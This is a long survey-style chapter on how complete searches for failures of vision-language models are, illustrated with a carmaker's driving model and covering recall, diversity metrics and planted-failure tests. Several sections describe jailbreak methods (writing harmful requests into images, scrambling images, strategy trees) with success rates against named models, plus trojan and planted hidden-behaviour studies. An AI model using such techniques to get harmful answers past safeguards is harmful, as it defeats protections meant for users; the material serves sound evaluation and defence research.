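Coverage figures describe tests that evaluators have run, and the choice of tests limits which failures can be found. Every search method varies only some features of the input, so it can't find a failure that depends on changing the others. Most methods also use a signal, such as the model's wrong answers, to choose the next test, and a poor signal can lead a search away from a failure mode it could have reached.

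### Human testers

People testing a model by hand can vary anything they think of, including the photograph, the question and the story around it. They decide what to try next from the model's last answer and their own sense of what would matter in use. People have found some of the best-known weaknesses of vision-language models (VLMs) this way. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* cites hand-built tests on which VLMs struggled with viewpoint, orientation and depth. In *ARMS*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) based an automated system on expert testing of several VLMs. They sorted the successful attacks into five patterns, such as hiding a harmful request in a realistic document, and then built programs to produce attacks of each kind.

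Human testers are limited mainly by speed. In the text-only comparison by Wei and colleagues, human experts found only about a quarter as many vulnerabilities as the automated search. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* argues that people concentrate on prominent objects and overlook small details, although it cites a general work on cognition for this and doesn't compare testers. The carmaker's staff would soon think of a child stepping out from behind a parked van, but they probably wouldn't try that scene at 64 camera offsets, and they couldn't hand-design a pixel pattern too faint to see.

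### Small changes to pixels

Programs can find those faint patterns. An early example, the fast gradient sign method, changes an image x to

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

L is the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, and the gradient ∇ₓL shows how the loss responds to each pixel value. The method changes every value by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, one step changes 3,072 values. Projected gradient descent repeats smaller steps of the same kind.

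The gradient gives much more information than a right or wrong answer, because it shows how to change the input to bring the model closer to an error, even when the model is still correct. But calculating it requires access to the model's internals. Chen, Liu and colleagues note that without such access, these attacks can take an impractical number of queries.

The limit ε also rules out most changes that occur on a road. If the carmaker allows each pixel value to change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, the search can't shift a cyclist half a metre to the left, since replacing pale road with a dark jacket changes some values by 100 or more. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, found evidence of this gap in image classifiers. Training a classifier on images from the fast gradient sign method made it more resistant to small changes, but their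 search over rotation, darkness and saturation still found failures further from the original images. That search misses failures caused by finely tuned pixel patterns, because no combination of rotation, darkness and saturation produces such a pattern.

### Text and layout inside images

Vision-language models can read words in a picture, so a model that refuses a harmful request as text may answer it when it is in an image. *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) compared several methods that exploit this, using 500 harmful requests. FigStep writes the request in the image. MML also alters the image, so the model has to restore it before reading the request. Both use fixed tests and don't adjust them based on the model's answers. SI-Attack rearranges pieces of the image and text, trying up to 20 arrangements. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer.

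| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 3.2 Vision | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| FigStep | 42.2 | 50.4 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| SI-Attack | 12.9 | 14.6 | 68.6 | 47.2 |
| MML | 0.0 | 27.2 | 97.8 | 60.4 |

An evaluator who used only FigStep would conclude that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were almost immune to text in images, but MML succeeded on most requests with both. On LLaVA-1.5, FigStep succeeded more often than MML, which scored zero. Li and colleagues explain that weaker models can't restore MML's altered pictures and so never read the request, which means the zero comes from poor vision and isn't evidence of safety.

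Slightly modifying a method can affect the results as much as switching to a different one. Adding a visual distraction to FigStep's images raised its success rate from 3.4 to 87.5 percent on GPT-4o and from zero to 51.5 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The zero on Claude, after 500 requests, applied only to one version of FigStep.

These experiments counted harmful answers, which the carmaker's VLM can't give because it only outputs "stop", "slow down" or "continue". The carmaker could still place words on billboards, vans and road signs in its test frames and check whether the answer changes. This would test for failures caused by words, but not for a failure to see an unlit cyclist on an empty road.

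### Questioners that learn from wrong answers

*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* trains one VLM to write questions that another answers incorrectly. The questioner writes questions about a photograph, and the target model answers them. A third model checks that each question is clear and answerable from the image, then judges the answer. The questioner gets a reward only if the question is valid and the answer is wrong, and a penalty if the question is invalid.

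The reward also depends on novelty, which is the sum of two scores. The first is 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest earlier question that the target got wrong on the same image. The second is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of earlier questions that began with the same two words. A question with a similarity of 0.9 and an opening that has appeared 99 times scores 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. One with a similarity of 0.3 and an opening that has appeared once scores 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, about 11 times as much.

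The researchers used 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes and a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, as both questioner and target. The target wrongly answered 32.2 percent of valid questions from an untrained questioner, 39.9 percent from the best simpler method, 47.6 percent from the trained questioner, and 50.7 percent when the trained questioner had first studied existing tests of known weaknesses. The exact rates are uncertain because Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers, and it agreed with human judges only 75 percent of the time.

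The search with the 47.6 percent failure rate reached 126 skills, while the one with the 50.7 percent rate reached 109, no more than the untrained questioner. These counts include every skill that appeared in more than 20 questions, whether or not the target failed at it, so they are not counts of failure modes.

The paper lists six skills as reached only by simpler methods, but elsewhere it reports results for a trained questioner on one of them, recognising parts of a user interface. The target failed on the six skills only about 28 percent of the time on average, and the paper suggests they are fairly mild weaknesses. But a larger questioner (7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion) did reach one of the six, reading waveforms, and the same target failed on 58 percent of its waveform questions. The simpler methods' low failure rate on that skill may have come from easy questions.

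The result was similar for a larger target model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which failed on 29 percent of the small questioner's questions and 39 percent of the larger one's. For user interfaces, the rate rose from 23.5 to 50 percent. A measured failure rate therefore depends on the questioner as well as the target, and an evaluator whose questioner is weaker than the target may overrate the target because the questioner missed some of its failures.

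This search varies the questions but not the photographs, so if none of the 1,000 photographs shows fog, it can't show how the model handles fog. The carmaker's VLM always gets the same question, so the carmaker would have to train a program that proposes scenes instead of questions.

### Searches over attack strategies

Other automated searches vary the image, the text and the idea behind them. *TRUST-VLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with six categories of harm. A language model chooses a harmful activity, then writes hints for the target VLM and a description for an image generator to draw. Two moderation models check the target's answer. If neither finds it harmful, a classifier identifies how the attack failed, such as the target refusing or changing the subject, and the language model revises the test.

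About 95 percent of these tests eventually succeeded against LLaVA-1.5, and 82 percent against GPT-4o. On LLaVA-1.5, the success rate rose quickly over the first few revisions and levelled off after about ten. Because a revision never changes the activity, the plateau means only that further rewording of those tests would add little, not that the search had finished.

TreeTeaming also invents new strategies. It arranges them in a tree, with broad ideas as branches and specific strategies as leaves, and tries each strategy on 50 randomly chosen requests. It then either refines a strategy that works or invents another. A strategy qualifies for refinement if its success rate exceeds

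max{0.4 × (1 − N/15), 0.1}

where N is the number of strategies so far. The bar is 24 percent after six strategies and reaches its floor of 10 percent by the twelfth. The program refines the most successful strategy above the bar, up to twice, and invents a new one when none qualifies. It stops at 15 strategies.

TreeTeaming had the highest success rate on 11 of 12 VLMs. The exception was GPT-4o, where MML, which uses fixed tests, reached 97.8 percent and TreeTeaming reached 87.6. The tree itself seems to help. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a plain list, success on GPT-4o fell to 71.8 percent and the strategies became less varied, because new ones tended to be minor variations on old ones.

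Reaching the limit of 15 doesn't show that the program could find no more strategies. The floor also excludes any strategy that works on fewer than one request in ten, even if it works every time on one rare kind of request. A good strategy can also score badly because of poor execution. Against Qwen3-VL-235B, using a stronger model to make the images and prompts raised the success rate from 76.4 to 89.8 percent, while using a stronger model for planning raised it only to 80.6 percent. With the weaker model making the images and prompts, the search may have abandoned strategies that would have worked.

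ARMS uses 17 attack strategies, often combining several in one attack. It stores the most harmful result for each pairing of a risk category with a strategy, and draws on similar past attacks when it plans a new one. On 60 harmful requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the answers had an average harmfulness score of 95.2 out of 100, which the paper reports as a success rate. When the researchers instead ran each strategy separately on every request and kept the highest score for each request, the average was 84.0. Testing all 17 strategies one at a time would have missed failures that appeared only when ARMS combined them.

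All three systems search for harmful answers. None of their judges would flag a VLM's failure to detect a cyclist, so the carmaker would have to change the judge as well as the attacks.

### Searches for failures of image generators

To search for failures in an image generator, testers vary the words in the prompt and judge the resulting images. Sagar and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion v1-4 using 21 base prompts with gaps for a descriptive word, a profession and a place. Each gap had three options, which gave 27 combinations per base prompt and 567 prompts in all. A reinforcement-learning program chose the words. Its reward came either from people, who scored the images for quality and bias, or from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text.

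The program found 85 failures, compared with 31 for random search and no more than 28 for the other methods. About 62 percent of the people the model drew were men, which fell to about 54 percent after the researchers retrained it on more balanced pictures. The combination that failed most often also changed, from a "distinct artist" in a research centre to a "distinct scientist" in a corporate office.

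Bias of this kind is hard to judge one image at a time. A single picture of a male scientist breaks no reasonable rule, but 90 men in a set of 100 might. CLIP compares one picture with one text, so its score can't directly measure a tendency to draw men. Sagar and colleagues report that the program learned similar behaviour from CLIP's scores and from people's, which may mean image quality influenced the human scores more than bias did.

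There are only 567 prompts, so an evaluator could test them all. Generating twenty images for each, or 11,340 in total, would support a claim to have tested the whole declared space. But neither that test nor the learned search would find failures involving words outside the lists. For example, the prompts might never ask for exactly five bicycles or a cup under a table.

### Why a high success rate can hide a narrow search

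A search that uses its own results has to divide its tests between exploitation (returning to conditions where the model has already failed) and exploration (trying new ones). Suppose the carmaker has 1,000 tests left. If it runs them all on cyclists at dusk, where the model fails 70 percent of the time, it gets 700 failures, all from a failure mode it already knew about. If it instead tries 20 frames in each of 50 new conditions, and the model fails on 80 percent of frames in three of them and 2 percent in the rest, it gets about 67 failures. The share of tests that find a failure drops from 70 to about 7 percent, but the carmaker discovers three new failure modes.

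Published results show the same trade-off between success rate and variety. When the learned questioner received no reward for novelty, the share of its questions that made the model fail rose from 47.6 to 66.7 percent, but it settled on a few templates, such as questions beginning "How many", and reached 108 skills instead of 126. In TRUST-VLM, giving the language model one example attack instead of eight raised the success rate from 95 to 97 percent and made the text and images less varied.

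Sagar and colleagues' program found 499 failures in AlexNet, an early image classifier, while random search found 33. But the program could choose from only 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and saturation, so many of the failures must have repeated a combination. The paper also reports an entropy of 5.69 for the program and 6.92 for random search. If these figures measure, in bits, how evenly each search used the 125 combinations, they are equivalent to using about 52 and 121 of them equally. For an evaluator who wants a complete list of failures, the program's lower entropy suggests that it concentrated on fewer combinations, though Sagar and colleagues present it as a sign of greater certainty.

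In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracked this narrowing in a text-only experiment. One language model learned to attack another and received a reward only for success. Tava measured the attacks' spread as the average distance between attacks on the same request. After 24 updates in each of three runs, the spread had fallen to 61 to 63 percent of its starting value, while the success rate had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs the spread first increased, to as much as 1.66 times its starting value, so an early check in those runs would have missed the narrowing. Tava chose the stopping point partly from interim results, which makes the exact percentages less reliable, but the spread fell in all three runs.

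Developers can build exploration into a search, but they often tune it for success. For each new request, ARMS ignores its memory with probability

εᵢ = 0.1 + 0.9 × e^−(i − 1)

where i is the number of the request. This probability is 100 percent for the first request, 43 percent for the second and 12 percent by the fifth. The researchers tested other schedules and found that this one gave the best attack score. Ignoring the memory every time lowered the score from 95.2 to 86.0. That is a sensible choice for showing that a model is vulnerable, but an evaluator who wants to find every failure mode might prefer the lower score if the extra exploration reached more of them.

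### Measuring the variety of findings

To detect a narrow search, researchers measure how different its tests are from one another. A common method converts each test into an embedding and takes 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs. Chen, Liu and colleagues used this measure to compare ARMS with three other methods. ARMS scored 0.42, and the best of the others scored 0.29.

The average distance between pairs of failures can make a search that found two failure modes appear more varied than one that found ten. Suppose one search finds 100 failures in two groups of 50, and another finds 100 in ten groups of ten. Failures within each group are identical. If the first search's two groups are 1 apart, its average is 0.51. If the second search's groups are each 0.5 from the others, its average is 0.45.

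The Vendi Score, which *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* uses, avoids this error. It estimates the effective number of different items in a set from all their pairwise similarities. In the example above, it gives 2.0 for the first search and 5.3 for the second. This ranks the searches correctly, but 5.3 is only about half of the ten groups. The score can also rank methods differently from other measures. The questioner that first studied existing tests had a Vendi Score of 85.4, compared with 65.0 for the other trained questioner, but it reached 17 fewer skills.

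For text, researchers often use Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences each prompt shares with the others. They subtract it from 1, so a higher score means more variety. Scores depend heavily on how researchers apply the measure. The TRUST-VLM paper gives an attack method called HADES a text diversity of 0.91, while the TreeTeaming paper gives it 0.47. The TreeTeaming paper compares its own score of 0.83 with the 0.88 that TRUST-VLM's developers published, but this difference may mean very little. FigStep scores zero because its text prompt never changes, even though the requests in its images do.

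A search can also exploit a measure used as its reward. In one version of the learned questioner, the novelty score depended only on the first word of each question, so the program changed that word and otherwise kept the same templates.

Most of these measures describe the tests, not the failures. A search could cover 126 skills and find nearly all its failures in five of them. To claim completeness, the carmaker should report how many failure modes were confirmed by a second test, how it grouped them and how many tests it ran on each. Programs that cluster a model's errors can help with the grouping.

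### Running a second method after the first

A search may stop finding new failure modes because none are left, or because the method has found all that it can. Running a different method is one way to tell which. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) did something close to this with text models in *Active Attacks*. They started with a search designed to find many kinds of harmful prompt, but it still tended to settle on a few easy ones. To improve it, they periodically trained the target model to refuse the prompts found so far, then reset the attacker to its original state. Prompts that had worked before no longer earned a reward, so the attacker had to look for different ones.

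The researchers then tested each search on a model trained to refuse the prompts the other search had found. The improved search succeeded 31.28 percent of the time, and the original search 0.07 percent. The improved search needed only 6 percent more computation, so the extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The ARMS paper reports a similar comparison for a VLM, although the method's developers designed the experiment to test a training set. They trained InternVL3-38B to refuse attacks that ARMS had found, then attacked it again with the same kind of harmful requests. SI-Attack's score fell from 67.7 to zero, while ARMS's fell from 98.5 to 69.6. An evaluator who relied on SI-Attack would have seen no remaining failures in a model that still gave harmful answers to many requests. Random search was misleading in the same way in Chaudhary and colleagues' household test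 of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Retraining the target can move failures as well as remove them, as the Stable Diffusion results suggest, where the worst combination of words changed after retraining. If the carmaker uses Yun and colleagues' approach, it should work on a copy of its VLM and retest every new failure mode on the original. A simpler option is to leave the model alone and stop the search from returning to conditions it has already reported.

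The carmaker could first repeat its search with a new random seed to see how much the result depends on chance. It should then use a method that varies something else. For instance, after a search over weather and hazards has stopped finding failures, it could try small pixel changes, lettering in the scene and unusual frames from its fleet. Any new failure mode would show that the earlier search had stopped finding failures because of its own limits.

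If the second method finds nothing, the evidence for completeness is stronger, but how much stronger depends on what the two methods share. Two searches that use the same judge will both miss any failure that the judge marks as correct. If both use a simulator that contains no deer, neither can find a failure involving deer.

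## Planting known failures to test the search

A second search can reveal failure modes that the first one missed, but it can't show what share the first one missed, because nobody knows how many failure modes an ordinary model has. To measure that share, evaluators can plant failures themselves. One team builds a model with failure modes that it has chosen and checked. Another team, which hasn't seen the list, runs its usual search on that model. If it finds 15 of 20 planted failure modes, the search's recall on them is 75 percent.

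A model with planted failures is a positive control for the search, the judge, and the people reading the results.

### How SpotCheck plants blind spots

Much of the research on planted failures concerns slice discovery. A slice discovery program takes a set of labelled images and a model's answers to them, and looks for groups of similar images on which the model does badly. It doesn't create new images, so it can only find failures that the set contains. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SpotCheck, a test for these programs.

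SpotCheck generates simple pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text, and trains image classifiers to detect whether a picture contains a square. The researchers choose one to three blind spots for each classifier, such as orange striped squares with text on a speckled background. They mislabel every training picture in a blind spot but label the test pictures correctly. The classifiers were about 99 percent accurate outside their blind spots and almost always wrong inside them, so the researchers knew essentially every failure mode of each classifier.

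Weaker methods of planting failures often didn't work. In a trial with 50 sets of blind spots, mislabelling half the pictures in each blind spot worked for 36 sets, and mislabelling 30 percent worked for only five. Leaving the blind-spot pictures out of training never worked, presumably because the classifier could generalise from the other pictures. So the carmaker can't assume that removing deer from its training images will plant a deer failure.

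### Deciding whether a search found a blind spot

A slice discovery program reports groups of images, and these rarely match the planted blind spots exactly. Plumb and colleagues say that a group belongs to a blind spot if at least 80 percent of the group's images come from that blind spot. The program has found a blind spot if the groups belonging to it together contain at least 80 percent of the blind spot's images. The discovery rate is the share of planted blind spots that the program finds. The false discovery rate is the share of reported groups that belong to no blind spot.

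Suppose the carmaker plants a failure involving cyclists in fog, who appear in 100 frames of its test set. The program reports a group of 50 frames, 45 of which show cyclists in fog. The group belongs to the blind spot but contains only 45 percent of it. A second group of 50 frames, including 40 more from the blind spot, raises the total to 85 percent, so the program has found the blind spot. But if the program puts all 100 frames in one group with 100 frames of deer at night, another planted failure, each blind spot makes up only half of the group and the program has found neither. Plumb and colleagues concluded that such merging explained a significant part of the failures of all four methods they tested.

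They ran the methods on 100 classifiers trained on synthetic pictures, then on classifiers trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

| Method | Blind spots found in synthetic pictures | False groups in synthetic pictures | Blind spots found in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

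The results for photographs are much lower even though the researchers relaxed both thresholds to 50 percent. Under that rule, reporting the merged group of cyclists and deer would count as finding both blind spots. The researchers also discarded 25 of the 90 classifiers trained on photographs because these hadn't learned all their planted blind spots. Narrow blind spots were especially hard to plant alongside others, so the remaining classifiers probably had more of the broad ones, which are easier to find.

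False discovery rates are missing for the photograph classifiers because these also have natural blind spots, so a group that matches no planted blind spot may still be a real failure. The rates for synthetic pictures leave out every classifier on which a method found nothing, which makes the methods look somewhat better than they are.

Recall fell as the number of blind spots rose from one to three. It also fell for narrower blind spots, except with Spotlight on the synthetic pictures. Each synthetic blind spot combined five to seven features. If each feature has an even chance of appearing, a blind spot with five features contains about one picture in 32, and one with seven contains about one in 128. In photographs, all four methods did worse on blind spots defined by two objects, such as elephants with people, than on those defined by one, such as zebras. A deployed model may well have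 dozens of failure modes, many of them narrow, so its evaluators should expect lower recall than they would measure in a test with one broad planted failure.

Recall also depended heavily on settings. As one setting of Spotlight varied, its discovery rate rose from 49 to 88 percent and then fell to 48 percent. Plumb and colleagues chose the settings using 20 extra classifiers whose blind spots they knew. The carmaker could do the same with planted failures, but it would then need a fresh set to measure recall, because settings chosen on the first set would suit that set unusually well.

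### Newer tests of slice discovery

Those four methods date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones have generally scored better, though on different measures. The Domino paper had already introduced a benchmark in which, according to Plumb and colleagues, each model had a single planted blind spot. It also proposed precision at 10, the measure that most later work uses. For each known failure mode, precision at 10 is the share of the top ten images in the best-fitting reported group that belong to that failure mode.

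A poor group can still score well on this measure. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds usually match the bird. The known failures are land birds on water and water birds on land. With an ordinary classifier, Domino scored 0.53, but only 5 percent of all the images in its best-fitting groups came from the known failure modes, so someone who looked past the first ten images would have seen mostly unrelated birds.

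CB-SLICE, the researchers' own method, scored between 0.78 and 1.00 on four data sets, while Domino scored between 0.41 and 0.86 on the same classifiers. But CB-SLICE can't be used on the carmaker's VLM, because the method works only with classifiers that first predict a list of named concepts, such as "medium size", and then derive the label from them.

Different tests of the same method can give different scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, give Domino a perfect 1.00 on Waterbirds. Part of the gap may arise because Konforti and colleagues had the methods search images from the training data, where birds on the wrong background are rare, instead of the official validation set, where the background doesn't predict the bird.

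Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark from natural failures. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, on more than 12,000 images. Three senior researchers then studied the errors and defined 42 failure modes, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching images to them. With a language model judging matches, Zhang and colleagues' method recovered 90 percent of the listed failure modes for object detection with 102 reported groups. *HiBug2* (2025), which searches combinations of tags, recovered 71 percent with 3,666 groups. Only 36 percent of those groups were relevant, so a reviewer would have to read more than 2,300 irrelevant ones.

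These recall figures are based on failures that weren't artificially planted, but they cover only the ones three experts noticed. The researchers also replaced every model error outside the list with the correct answer, so the methods didn't have to distinguish the listed failures from other mistakes, as they would in a real search.

### When people misread what the search found

Even a correct group of images is only useful if somebody can describe what the images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs on which an object classifier did badly. None of the failures had been planted. The students wrote down where they thought the model failed for each group, and the researchers tested each description on other photographs that matched it. The researchers counted a description as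 correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on those photographs than on photographs of the object in general.

The researchers found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 70 of these (51 percent) were correct. The share of correct descriptions was 73 percent for groups from Domino, 49 percent for groups from PlaneSpot and 35 percent for random collections of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random collections was statistically significant. Three students described each group, and all three agreed on only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot.

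The number of images in a group that fitted a student's description had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises 90 percent of zebras pictured with people. A program that picks out the other 10 percent will return a neat group of failures, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the model can't recognise any zebra pictured with people.

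In a planted test, the carmaker should therefore score the written list of failure modes that its search team would hand to the developers. If the program isolates the cyclists in fog but the team writes "cyclists on wet roads", the search has missed the planted failure.

### Trojans hidden in an image classifier

A trojan is a planted failure that occurs when a particular trigger appears in the input. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a series of 27 trojan-detection tasks between 2020 and 2024, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026). A smaller contest in 2024, described by Casper, Yun and colleagues in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), came closer to a blind test of red-teaming. It used a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and contained 16 trojans. An earlier paper, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks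 with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), had already revealed 12 of them. Four of the 12 were triggered by a small patch pasted into the picture, four by a change of visual style and four by an ordinary object, such as a fork.

The organisers kept the other four triggers secret, and all four were ordinary objects. A spoon, for example, could make the classifier output "lawn mower". Two of the five entries identified all four triggers, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon.

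Entrants had help that a real search team wouldn't have. They knew how many secret trojans there were and which wrong answer each one produced. The two entries that found all four also compared the classifier with one that had no trojans. The carmaker has no flawless copy of its own VLM to compare against when it searches for natural failures.

The contest also showed that a frequent failure can be hard to identify. In another part of the contest, people looked at pictures or captions produced by each method and picked the trigger from eight options. Style triggers remained the hardest to identify, although they worked on 82 to 100 percent of images. The known object triggers worked on only 31 to 43 percent, but several methods helped people identify them.

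### The error-seeding estimate

When the carmaker searches a copy of its own VLM that contains planted failures, the search will also find natural failure modes. The carmaker can then use the share of planted failures it finds to help estimate how many natural ones the search missed. Software testers call this technique error seeding.

Suppose the carmaker plants 20 failure modes and the search finds 15 of them, along with 30 natural ones. Its recall on the planted failures is 15/20, or 75 percent. If it also found 75 percent of the natural ones, their total is

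30 ÷ 0.75 = 40

so about ten remain undiscovered.

Twenty planted failures give only a rough measure of recall. If a search finds 15 of them, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its recall runs from 51 to 91 percent. If it also finds 30 natural failure modes, dividing 30 by each end of the interval gives a total of roughly 33 to 59, so the search may have missed as few as three or as many as 29. This range is a little too narrow, because the number of natural failures found also depends on chance. A search with exactly 75 percent recall would find 30 out of 40 only on average. Allowing for chance in both counts widens the range for the total to about 31 to 63.

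Even if the search finds all 20 planted failures, the lower end of the confidence interval for its recall is 83 percent, so it could still have missed about six failure modes besides the 30 it found. To show with 95 percent confidence that recall is at least 95 percent, the carmaker would have to plant 59 failures, and the search would have to find every one.

The estimate also requires counting failure modes consistently. *HiBug2* reports that repairing one group of failures also improved the model on overlapping groups, so the groups weren't separate faults. If the 30 unplanted failures the carmaker found turn out to be 15 failure modes, each described twice, the estimated total falls from 40 to 20.

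The most doubtful assumption is that planted and natural failures are equally easy to find. Suppose the VLM has 30 broad and 30 narrow natural failure modes, and the search finds 90 percent of broad failures but only 10 percent of narrow ones. On average, it will find 27 broad natural failure modes and three narrow ones, or 30 in total. If the carmaker plants 16 broad failures and four narrow ones, the search will find about 15 of these 20. Those are the same figures as before, so the carmaker will again estimate that there are 40 natural failure modes, though there are 60.

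It could avoid this error by estimating each kind separately. If it plants 20 narrow failures and finds two, its recall on them is 10 percent, and it would estimate a total of 30 from its three natural finds, which is correct. But the 95 percent interval for two out of 20 is 1.2 to 32 percent, so the number of narrow natural failure modes could be from about nine to 240. Seeding therefore gives a useful total only for kinds of failure the search already finds fairly often. Evaluators who can't plant failures can instead compare the findings of two searches, with a method called capture–recapture.

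### Why planted failures can be easier or harder to find

Planted failures often have unnaturally sharp edges. SpotCheck's classifiers got nearly everything wrong inside a blind spot and almost nothing wrong outside it, while a natural failure mode may affect 65 percent of images and fade out gradually. Plumb and colleagues say it is an open question whether blind spots created by mislabelling differ from natural ones. The people who plant the failures may also think like the people searching for them. If both teams at the carmaker work from the same list of weather and hazards, the search will do well on the planted failures, but that result won't measure its recall on failures outside the list.

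Other planted failures are unusually hard to find because the failure rate doesn't rise as the search gets closer to them. Suppose the carmaker's VLM fails on 20 percent of cyclists in late afternoon, 45 percent at sunset and 70 percent at dusk. An adaptive search can follow the rising failure rate to the worst conditions. But a trojan that requires a cyclist, fog and a yellow van may have no effect when any of the three is missing, so the search finds no sign of it until it tries all three together.

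The method of planting also affects how easy a failure is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted the same behaviours in language models by training some on documents about the behaviour and others on examples of it. An automated investigator had more success with the models trained on documents.

### Building a positive control

The carmaker's best source of planted failures is its own record of natural ones. If last year's VLM failed on cyclists at dusk and retraining fixed the problem, the old version can serve as a positive control, provided the search team doesn't know about the failure. But using only old failures would make the search look better than it is, because somebody has already found them. The carmaker should add failures suggested by outsiders, including some that involve conditions missing from its list, and vary how narrow the failures are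 and how often each one occurs.

To plant a new failure, the carmaker can train a copy of the VLM to give wrong answers on the chosen scenes, or put a program around the VLM that changes its answer whenever those scenes appear. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes 130 test models built the second way. Each one combined an object detector with a second detector for some condition, such as a beach setting, and lowered the object's score when the condition was absent. Adding a program avoids the risk that training won't work. But the failure lies outside the original network, so a search that uses the network's gradients or internal activity may be unable to detect it.

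The planting team then has to confirm that each failure is there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. Each model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and had to show it more often than an ordinary model by over 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the confidence interval. Only seven passed. If a search found the behaviour in those seven and the evaluators counted the other six as misses, they would report a recall of 54 percent instead of 100 percent.

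Established benchmarks need the same check. Konforti and colleagues note that their classifiers correctly labelled about 80 percent of land birds on water, although Waterbirds treats these pictures as a known failure. With a threshold of 60 percent, the carmaker wouldn't count that as a failure mode. It should measure each planted failure on new images, both inside and just outside the chosen set, and record any cases where the planting didn't work. If planting fails more often for narrow failures, the recall figure will mostly describe broad ones.

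Before the search begins, the planting team should seal its list of planted failures and write down what will count as a match. "Cyclists in poor visibility" might count as finding a planted failure involving cyclists in fog, or it might be too vague, and deciding this afterwards would let the carmaker adjust its own measured recall. The search team should use the same budget, tools and judge as in the real campaign. It should also search a copy with nothing planted, without knowing which copy is which. Any failure modes it reports in that copy need a retest, because they may be natural. If the search reliably finds the planted failures, finding no failures in the real VLM becomes stronger evidence that failures of those kinds are absent.

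## Estimating how many failure modes remain

Evaluators can also estimate what a search has missed by counting how often it found each failure mode, which doesn't require planting any. Ecologists estimate the number of species in a forest this way. If nearly every beetle they trap belongs to a species they have caught many times, few beetles in the forest are likely to belong to a species they haven't caught. If they have caught many species only once, there are probably others they haven't caught.

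*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to software testing. Each test input corresponds to a trapped animal, and the animal's species corresponds to some behaviour that testers can recognise, such as the path the input takes through the program. For a vision model, each failure can be treated as an animal and its failure mode as the species.

Suppose the carmaker tests its VLM on randomly and independently chosen frames until it has 200 failures. Reviewers sort the failures into 40 failure modes. Twelve modes appear once, six appear twice, and the other 22 appear three times or more.

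### The chance that the next failure is new

Imagine removing one of the 200 failures and checking whether its mode appears among the other 199. It does, unless the failure is one of the 12 whose mode appears only once. So 12 of the 200 failures, or 6 percent, would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The order of independent draws doesn't matter, so 6 percent is also a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next failure will belong to a new mode. This is the Good–Turing estimate,

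f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of modes seen exactly once and n is the number of failures.

The algebra confirms the argument. If mode i accounts for a share pᵢ of all failures, the chance that it appears exactly once among n failures is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all modes and dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term is the chance that none of the first n − 1 failures belongs to mode i and the next one does. The sum is therefore the chance that the next failure after n − 1 belongs to a new mode. The carmaker has n failures, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

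Alan Turing devised the estimate while breaking the Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, compared several ways of calculating its uncertainty. With f₂ as the number of modes seen exactly twice, one 95 percent interval is

f₁/n ± 1.96 × √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n

For the carmaker, this is 6 percent plus or minus 4.8, or about 1 to 11 percent. In the researchers' simulations, this interval worked well when the square root was at least 2, and here it is 4.9. For smaller values, they recommend a formula based on the Poisson distribution. If all the carmaker's modes had appeared three times or more, the first formula would give exactly zero with no uncertainty, while the Poisson formula would give a more believable range of zero to 1.8 percent.

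Better estimators exist, but they wouldn't narrow this range much. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) used a genetic algorithm to search for a better formula for each sample. The resulting estimators had a mean squared error about 80 percent of Good–Turing's, so their typical error was about a tenth smaller.

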